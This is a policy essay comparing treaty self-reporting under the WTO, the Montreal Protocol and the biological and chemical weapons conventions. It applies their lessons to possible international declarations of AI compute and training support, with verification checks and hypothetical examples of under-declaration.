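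Almost every WTO member is also a party to the Protocol. Nearly all of the 93 members that had not filed a 2025 subsidy report by October 2026 must therefore have submitted their ozone data for 2024. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which has filed no subsidy report for at least four cycles, submitted its 2025 HFC data in February 2026, seven months early, though it had a particular reason to hurry because it had exceeded its limit the year before. A general shortage of officials cannot explain why the same governments are so much better at reporting on ozone than on subsidies.

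Countries may comply with the Montreal Protocol's reporting duty partly because they have officials assigned to it. The Protocol's Multilateral Fund helps developing countries pay for an ozone office and new factory equipment. By December 2025 it had authorised $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to EIA, an environmental campaign group. That averages about $30 million per country. In November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left unspent from earlier periods, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The fund's managers also use the yearly data, so developing countries have a practical reason to report it.

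Funding cannot be the whole explanation, because rich countries receive none and nearly all of them file too. Iceland was one of four parties still missing data at the end of October 2025, along with Armenia, Comoros, and Sao Tome and Principe. At their annual meeting, the parties named all four, declared them in breach, and referred them to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments that reviews such cases. Three had filed by the following July.

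The parties can go further when a country exceeds its limits. In November 2025 they suspended trade with North Korea in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older class of refrigerant, the first time they had imposed such a penalty on any country. They relied on North Korea's own data, which showed that it had exceeded its limits in 2021, 2023 and 2024. A government that had reported lower figures might have escaped the penalty. The suspension probably has little effect on North Korea, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to it after 2021, but it could tempt another government that exceeds its limits to falsify its next report.

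### How the ozone data get checked

The Ozone Secretariat can compare what two governments report about the same shipment. For 2024, exporting countries named the destination of 99 per cent of their exports, and importing countries named the source of 72 per cent of their imports. If one country reports selling 100 tonnes to a neighbour that reports buying 60, either a report is wrong or some of the shipment has gone missing. The check depends partly on governments' interest in it. In 2026 the Secretariat offered 71 exporting countries the figures importers had reported about them, and 25 accepted.

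Questions from the Montreal Protocol's Secretariat also uncover honest errors. Eight parties left cells blank in their 2024 forms, and all confirmed that they meant zero. Zambia appeared to have exceeded its HFC limit until its officials checked the figures against customs records and found that they had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as their ingredients. Inspection plays almost no part, because the protocol's Implementation Committee may gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation, and a Secretariat official knew of no case of it doing so.

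None of this caught the largest known gap in the reports. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and an ingredient of non-stick plastics, also produce HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) used measurements of the air to estimate emissions of about 14,000 tonnes in 2023, five times what countries had reported for 2021. The Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel reached a similar result in its *SAP Report on HFC 23*, which put the unexplained emissions for 2023 at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes and found that other known sources could not account for them.

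Measurements also suggest that eastern China alone emitted about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported 900 for the whole country. This is strong evidence that the reports are wrong, but it does not show why. Factory owners may have misled the government, or destruction equipment may work less well than its operators assume. Ben Adam, the study's lead author, told Inside Climate News (*A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*) that countries were not destroying the gas "for whatever reason".

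The parties have responded cautiously. In November 2025 the Montreal Protocol Meeting of the Parties asked for more analysis and invited countries with HCFC-22 factories to explain their methods. A year later it encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on terms for hosting new monitoring stations in regions that have few. Air measurements had more effect in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make foam, were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

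### Biological weapons: reports that nobody checks

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, have exchanged yearly reports since 1987. These reports, called "confidence-building measures", cover high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. The commitment to file is political and not part of the treaty text. Members last changed the forms in 2011, and only slightly, according to a United Nations meeting transcript.

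Just over half of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) filed reports in 2023. The rate has risen steadily for about a decade, according to CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, while the WTO's rate for subsidies has fallen. Penalties don't explain the rise, because a member that doesn't file is only left off the published list of those that did. Reports are due on 15 April, but the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* tells governments that a late report is "much better than failing to make a submission at all".

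A member of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) can keep its report from the public. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues count this restricted access as a weakness, along with low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, and a lack of analysis. CBW Events adds that governments may file less because they can't see what the reports achieve.

The Soviet Union filed a report every year from the first, but its reports were almost worthless because they disclosed nothing about its biological weapons programme, the largest in the world. Other members learned of the deception after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American officials pressed Moscow in private, and in 1992 Russia acknowledged the Soviet programme in its own yearly report.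 The American government has since complained that Russia's reports do not fully account for what became of it.

A member that suspects a false report can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected it. Since 2023 a working group has discussed ways to strengthen the treaty, including its reporting. The group was still revising its draft report at the end of August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

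### Chemical weapons: declarations with inspectors

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, must declare any chemical weapons within 30 days of joining. Each year they must also declare factories that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities. Nearly all of the more than 190 members have made the first declaration. Compliance with the yearly requirement is harder to measure, because a member without relevant factories or trade may have nothing to declare, and an outsider cannot tell this from neglect.

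Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, counted the declared weapons and watched members destroy them until the work ended in 2023. In a normal year they also visit about 240 of the roughly 5,000 chemical plants open to inspection. They are therefore good at checking whether a declared item is as described, but finding something a government has left out is much harder. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site in another member's territory, but none appears ever to have done so.

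Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. The OPCW oversaw their removal and destruction. In 2014 it also set up a team to check whether the declaration was complete. The team interviewed officials, compared documents and took samples, some of which contained traces of nerve agents that Syria could not explain. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration under questioning. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

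Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Syria still didn't declare the rest of its chemical weapons programme. The OPCW gained much better access only after the government fell in December 2024. In 2025 it said that more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme, in addition to the 26 or so that Syria had declared. Inspectors had detected within a few years that the declaration was false, but the full extent of the omissions remained hidden for more than a decade.

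### What could explain the differences

| | WTO subsidies | Montreal Protocol | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing rate | 44% after 16 months | 98% after one month | Just over half | Nearly all, for the first declaration |
| Help with reporting | Mostly training | Large grants | Some training | Some training |
| Inspection | None | By invitation, apparently never used | None | Routine |
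| What states report | Programmes that need legal judgement | Quantities of listed chemicals | Laboratories, research and outbreaks | Weapons, factories and chemicals |
| How omissions came to light | Public budgets (Germany) | Air measurements | A defector | Samples, interviews and attacks |

Inspection does not seem necessary for a high filing rate, since ozone reporting is nearly universal without it. It matters more for accuracy, though the Syrian case suggests it is only a partial remedy. Funding probably helps poor countries file, but it can also distort what they report if a larger figure brings a larger grant or a looser limit. This is one reason to examine requests to change past data carefully.

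The kind of information reported may also matter. Officials reporting under the Montreal Protocol on ozone add up tonnes from import licences, which takes none of the legal judgement that subsidy reports require. Chemicals also leave physical traces, while a subsidy such as a cheap loan does not. HFC-23, for example, stays in the air for centuries, and a measuring station can detect it without the producing country's consent.

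Having few sites does little to make reports easier to check if nobody may enter them. Only a few dozen factories make HCFC-22, far fewer than the chemical plants open to OPCW inspectors, yet the HFC-23 gap has persisted for years.

Commercial secrecy is an obstacle to self-reporting, though governments have sometimes found ways around it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and visits to the biological weapons treaty, partly because it feared they would expose companies' secrets and its own defence research. Chemical companies have secrets too, but they helped design inspection rules that limit what inspectors can see and take away from their plants. The ozone reports mostly avoid the problem because they give national totals.

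Four treaties are too few to show which of these differences matters most. The Montreal Protocol combines grants, simple data, a compliance committee and the threat of trade measures, and any or all of these could explain its high filing rate. Governments also chose the rules, and they may have accepted strict ones for ozone because substitutes for the banned chemicals were becoming available. Those substitutes would also have left governments with less to lose by reporting honestly. In that case, the availability of substitutes would explain both the strict rules and the high filing rate.

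The known cases of false reporting are even less suitable for a ranking, because they are only the ones somebody discovered. Without Pasechnik, other governments might have thought for years that the Soviet reports merely lacked detail. A treaty with good detection can therefore appear to have more dishonest members than a treaty with no detection.

Comparing the same government's record under many treaties would be more informative, because its overall capacity stays roughly constant while the rules differ. Researchers could use data like those Karlas collected to compare whether governments file reports. To compare accuracy, they would also need independent evidence of what each government should have reported, which few treaties provide.

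## What the record implies for AI agreements on compute and training support

No international agreement appears to oblige governments to declare their compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The United States and China discussed AI at two summits in late 2026, but neither summit created such a duty. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions chips, data centres or training runs. Governments would use the incident channel after something had gone wrong, not to describe their normal operations as they would in a declaration.

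In November the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how this would work. Just before the summit, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Such controls make declarations harder to negotiate, because a government that obtained chips despite the controls would expose its suppliers by declaring them.

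### What companies already have to report

The EU has a reporting duty based on computing power, but it applies to companies. *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, published online by the European Commission, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose AI model meeting the Act's threshold, or of the developer learning that it will. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, give the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train the model.

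Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take about 290,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 10,000 chips.

These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It may have limited capacity to check the answers, since the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts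 Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model even if its developer does not notify it, and it must publish a list of the models covered. The WTO Secretariat has no comparable power over an unreported subsidy. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that keeping a model in-house may not exempt it from the Act. But the Commission has legal authority over companies that operate in Europe, while under a treaty governments would do the reporting, and no regulator has similar authority over them. Article 52 also concerns individual models, not the number of chips a company owns or the public money it receives.

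The United States briefly imposed a similar duty through President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What a declaration would contain

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements to control AI hardware. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five would have chip owners report how they use their chips. None of the measures it compares is a declaration of support for training AI models, such as government money or cheap power. That is understandable, because the proposals aim to prevent dangerous training, and the danger does not depend on who pays for it. Declarations could still be useful, since a government often commits money to a data centre long before any chips arrive.

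The distinction between declaring ownership and declaring use comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Under its framework, organisations with thousands of high-end chips, such as AI developers and cloud companies, would declare both. An ownership declaration would cover the clusters (groups of linked chips) that an organisation owns. A use declaration would include trained models, data and code. Because these are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, the paper proposes that companies submit them through secure technology that lets a verifier run agreed tests without seeing the contents.

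Ownership is less sensitive, although an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

A verifier would then have four things to establish:

1. Owners used their chips as they declared.
2. The declared uses comply with the agreement.
3. Nobody used the declared clusters for large undeclared work.
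4. No large undeclared clusters exist.

A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so a system that does three of these well and one badly offers little protection. Finding undeclared clusters is probably the hardest, and some research leaves it out. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The owner would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. This could expose undeclared work at a known site, but it cannot help find a secret one.

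*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats self-reporting as a starting point. Governments would list the data centres that house AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of the chips was there, and cameras could watch the chips between visits. These measures need political will but no new technology. By contrast, the paper estimated in 2024 that chips able to report their own location securely were at least two years away.

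A small random sample can reveal that declared chips are missing. Suppose a government lists 10,000 chips at one site but has moved 500 of them elsewhere. An inspector who checks for 60 chips picked at random from the list has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But if the government had never listed the 500 chips, the inspector would find nothing wrong. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible for new chips because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. But millions of chips are already in use, and locating those would depend much more on what governments declare.

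### How far WTO rules reach support for AI

The SCM Agreement already covers some government support for AI, mostly for hardware, because it applies only to support that goes to producers of goods.

| Measure | Notifiable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to one chip factory | Yes | Chips are goods, and the grant is specific |
| State bank loan to a maker of AI servers | Yes, if the bank is a public body, the rate is below the market's and the loan is specific | Servers are goods |
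| Cheap electricity for chip factories only | Yes, if the price is below the market's | The factories produce goods |
| Cheap electricity for data centres only | Probably not | Data centres sell computing, which is a service |
| Vouchers that AI start-ups spend on cloud computing | Probably not | The start-ups mostly sell online services |
| Tax credit for data centres that buy domestic chips | Arguably | The operators sell services, but the condition favours domestic goods |
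| Lower profit tax for all companies | No | It is not specific |

The large American chip award that China criticised in the SCM Committee clearly falls in the first row, so the United States has to notify it. The OECD's company data suggest that many other governments also support their chip makers heavily.

A government that gives a chip maker $1 billion to expand production clearly has to include the grant in its subsidy notification. The rules probably do not cover $1 billion in vouchers given to an AI developer to rent chips, even though the vouchers may end up paying for the same chips.

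It is also unclear whether members must report support for training a model that customers download, because they have never settled whether software delivered online is a good or a service. The WTO's services agreement requires members to exchange information about their service subsidies as part of negotiations on future rules, but none have been agreed. The subsidy chapter that the EU and Australia concluded in 2026 does cover services, so a similar chapter between other governments could cover most training support.

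Article XXI of the GATT lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Lawyers disagree about whether this exception extends to the SCM Agreement, but a government that did not want to report support for a military AI data centre would probably invoke it.

### Problems that compute and subsidies share

Definitions would cause as much trouble for compute as the specificity test does for subsidies. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed treaty thresholds that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or also its later improvement and use. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for initial training and another 3 × 10²⁴ to improve the model. Under a threshold of 10²⁵, the model is reportable if both stages count and exempt if only the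 first does, so two honest governments could report it differently.

Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle for an AI agreement than it is for subsidy reporting. A subsidy report may embarrass a government or help a foreign competitor, but a declaration of use concerns technology governments consider vital to their security. If an AI agreement copied the fisheries agreement's exemption for confidential information, a government could exempt nearly everything that mattered. A clause that required data only "to the extent possible" would have much the same effect.

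National governments would depend less on local governments to report chips than to report financial support. They can order companies to report their chips, and a few companies own most of them. But provinces and cities can attract data centres with land, cheap power and tax breaks. To declare that support, a national ministry would need the same kind of local figures that governments often fail to collect for their subsidy notifications.

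The proposals are also vague about penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze responses to violations. Baker and colleagues mention sanctions, export controls and even attacks, but they focus on detection and do not say who would decide to act. A mild response, such as the loss of a committee chair, would hardly deter a government that expected a military advantage from secret training. A severe response would be risky for the governments that carried it out.

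### Where compute is easier to check

Most AI chips are in a few countries, above all the United States and China. An agreement could therefore start with a handful of governments, all of which have enough officials to report. They would be unlikely to go years without reporting, as the poorest WTO members do, so the submission rate would probably be close to 100 per cent and would be a poor measure of how well the agreement worked. The main concern would be that capable governments leave things out of their reports, as it is with large members' subsidy reports.

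Chips also leave more evidence than subsidies do. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Sales records can therefore provide an independent count of chips. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Outsiders cannot compile similar figures for below-market loans.

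However, knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Epoch AI identified data centres housing only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could form 100 clusters of 10,000, each able to reach the EU's threshold in about a month.

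Satellites can find many large sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively hid them. They acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

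A site too small for satellites to find reliably can still train a large model. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 29 days to reach 10²⁴, the ceiling in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so the ceiling would have to fall over time, and more of the relevant sites would become too small to detect.

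The comparison with subsidies may therefore give too pessimistic a picture of large data centres and too optimistic a picture of small ones. It probably also understates governments' motives for concealment, because a government that hides a steel subsidy protects some sales, while one that hides a training run may believe its security depends on it.

### A hypothetical declaration

Suppose a country's government, companies and universities control AI chips equivalent to 500,000 H100s. An agreement requires the government to declare every site in its territory with at least 1,000 chips, but lets it withhold confidential information. The government declares 400,000 chips, or 80 per cent of the total.

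| What the country controls | Chips | Declared? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four commercial data centres | 400,000 | Yes | – |
| A military data centre | 30,000 | No, because the government calls it confidential | Satellite images, since the site draws about 30 MW, unless it is underground or disguised |
| 40 university and company clusters of 500 chips | 20,000 | No, because each is below the threshold | Sales records |
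| Chips that a company rents abroad | 25,000 | No, because they are outside the country | The host country's declaration or the cloud company's records |
| Chips bought through intermediaries to evade export controls | 25,000 | No, because the government wants to hide them | Sales that do not match any declared owner, or a whistleblower |

Only the last omission clearly breaks the agreement, but other governments would see only that chips were missing. The small clusters might also be a problem, because if the government could link all 40 efficiently, it would have enough computing power to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. Baker and colleagues would count scattered chips as one cluster if a single organisation controlled them, but outsiders might not know who controlled them.

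The agreement also requires an account of how the four commercial data centres used their chips over the year. The figures below are based on the same chip performance as before.

| Use | Million chip-days |
|---|---|
| Training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.7 |
| Training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 |
| Running models for customers | 100 |
| Idle or under repair | 20 |
| Total declared | 130 |
| Available (400,000 chips for 365 days) | 146 |

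The missing 16 million chip-days are 11 per cent of the total, but they would be enough for a third training run of about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost twice the size of the largest one declared. A careful cheat would add them to the customers' row so that the account balanced. A verifier could detect this only by taking power readings from the chips or rerunning samples of the declared work. Such measurements have margins of error, and an error of 11 per cent would hide the run.

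Finally, the government declares a $2 billion grant to a chip factory as its only training support. It leaves out three other measures:

- A province sells electricity to the four data centres at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour below the market price. They draw about 400 MW all year, so the discount is worth $105 million. The utility's published prices or the operators' accounts could reveal it.
- A state bank lends an AI developer $5 billion at 3 percentage points below the commercial rate, which saves the developer $150 million a year. Its accounts might show an unusually low interest bill, if it publishes them.
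- The government rents 10,000 chips for 90 days and lets the developer use them for free. At $2 per chip-hour, this is worth about $43 million. Procurement records could reveal the payment, though perhaps not who used the chips.

Satellites and chip registries would not reveal this support. Declarations of funding would need separate checks, which would be about as weak as those on subsidy notifications.

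### Choices for the design of an agreement

Governments are more likely to report well if they have to count things, as under the Montreal Protocol, than if they have to make legal judgements. An AI agreement could list the chips it covers by model, so officials would not have to decide what counts as an AI chip, but the list would need frequent updates. Scher and Thiergart instead use the criteria in American export controls, such as a chip's total performance. Those criteria would cover new models automatically but leave more room for argument.

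Chip makers and chip owners should both report each sale. The Ozone Secretariat finds discrepancies by comparing exporters' figures with importers', and a similar comparison would be easier for AI chips because few companies make them. This comparison would be the best check on small clusters, which satellites cannot find. It would not catch a buyer who secretly resold chips, so owners would also have to report resales.

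The agreement should base exemptions for small owners on size rather than on their claim that they cannot report. A size limit avoids the loophole that the fisheries agreement leaves for industrial fleets, as long as clusters under common control are counted together.

A government could declare the number of chips at a secret site without revealing the location. In the example above, an entry for 30,000 chips at an undisclosed site would let other governments compare the country's total with sales records. An AI agreement could also let inspectors visit such a site under special rules, like those for chemical weapons inspections at plants with commercial secrets.

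Reports under an AI agreement would have to be much more frequent than under the SCM Agreement. A subsidy report that arrives sixteen months late still describes programmes that may run for years, but in that time an AI developer could complete several training runs and replace many of its chips. The EU's two-week deadline is a better model for training runs, and a report every three or six months might be enough for chips.

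Negotiators should write penalties into the original agreement, because WTO members tried to add them later and failed. A suitable penalty in an AI agreement might be to pause chip deliveries to a government that misses a reporting deadline or refuses to answer questions. The penalty for a missing or false report should be heavier than the penalty for an honestly reported violation. Otherwise governments would have a reason to falsify their figures, as North Korea may have under the Montreal Protocol.

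Someone other than the reporting government should be able to add entries that the government left out, as the European Commission can for AI models. A treaty body could publish its own estimate of each country's chips next to the declared number. Governments would then have to explain any difference, and outsiders could judge whether a report was complete, not just whether it had arrived.

If an AI agreement covers training support, it should include services, or a government could move its support from chip factories to cloud vouchers. It should also require the names of recipients, because outsiders need them to compare a government's declaration with company accounts.

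### The case for starting with self-reports

Self-reporting is inexpensive, and governments could begin within months, whereas many of the technical checks still need years of research. It would also give inspectors the list of sites they will need to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter a control system through the declarations governments make when they join.

A specific declaration also gives other governments something to test. Syria's list of its chemical weapons was false, but it gave inspectors specific claims to question. If a government has declared nothing, it is harder to show that it has hidden anything.

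In their new dialogue, the United States and China could start by exchanging lists of data centres with more than 100,000 chips. Each government can probably already find most of the other's large sites, so neither would give away much. They would learn whether they count chips the same way, and each could check the other's list against its own intelligence. If a list left out a known site, that would be an early warning that the other side's reporting might be incomplete.

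The main objection is that unverified declarations could create false confidence, as the Soviet reports on biological weapons could have done. A government would take that risk if it limited its own AI training because a rival had declared few chips. The draft treaty on superintelligence would require chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot rule out that they are doing prohibited work, and inspectors or other approved methods would have to confirm that they stay off. Few governments would accept that today, but they could exchange lists without agreeing to limit training, and a false list would then do less damage.

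Another risk is that governments never go beyond the first step. WTO members have not done so in three decades of subsidy reporting. An AI agreement could reduce this risk if its original text set a date for the first inspections. A government that later changed its mind would then have to break the agreement or withdraw from it, instead of blocking a new decision.
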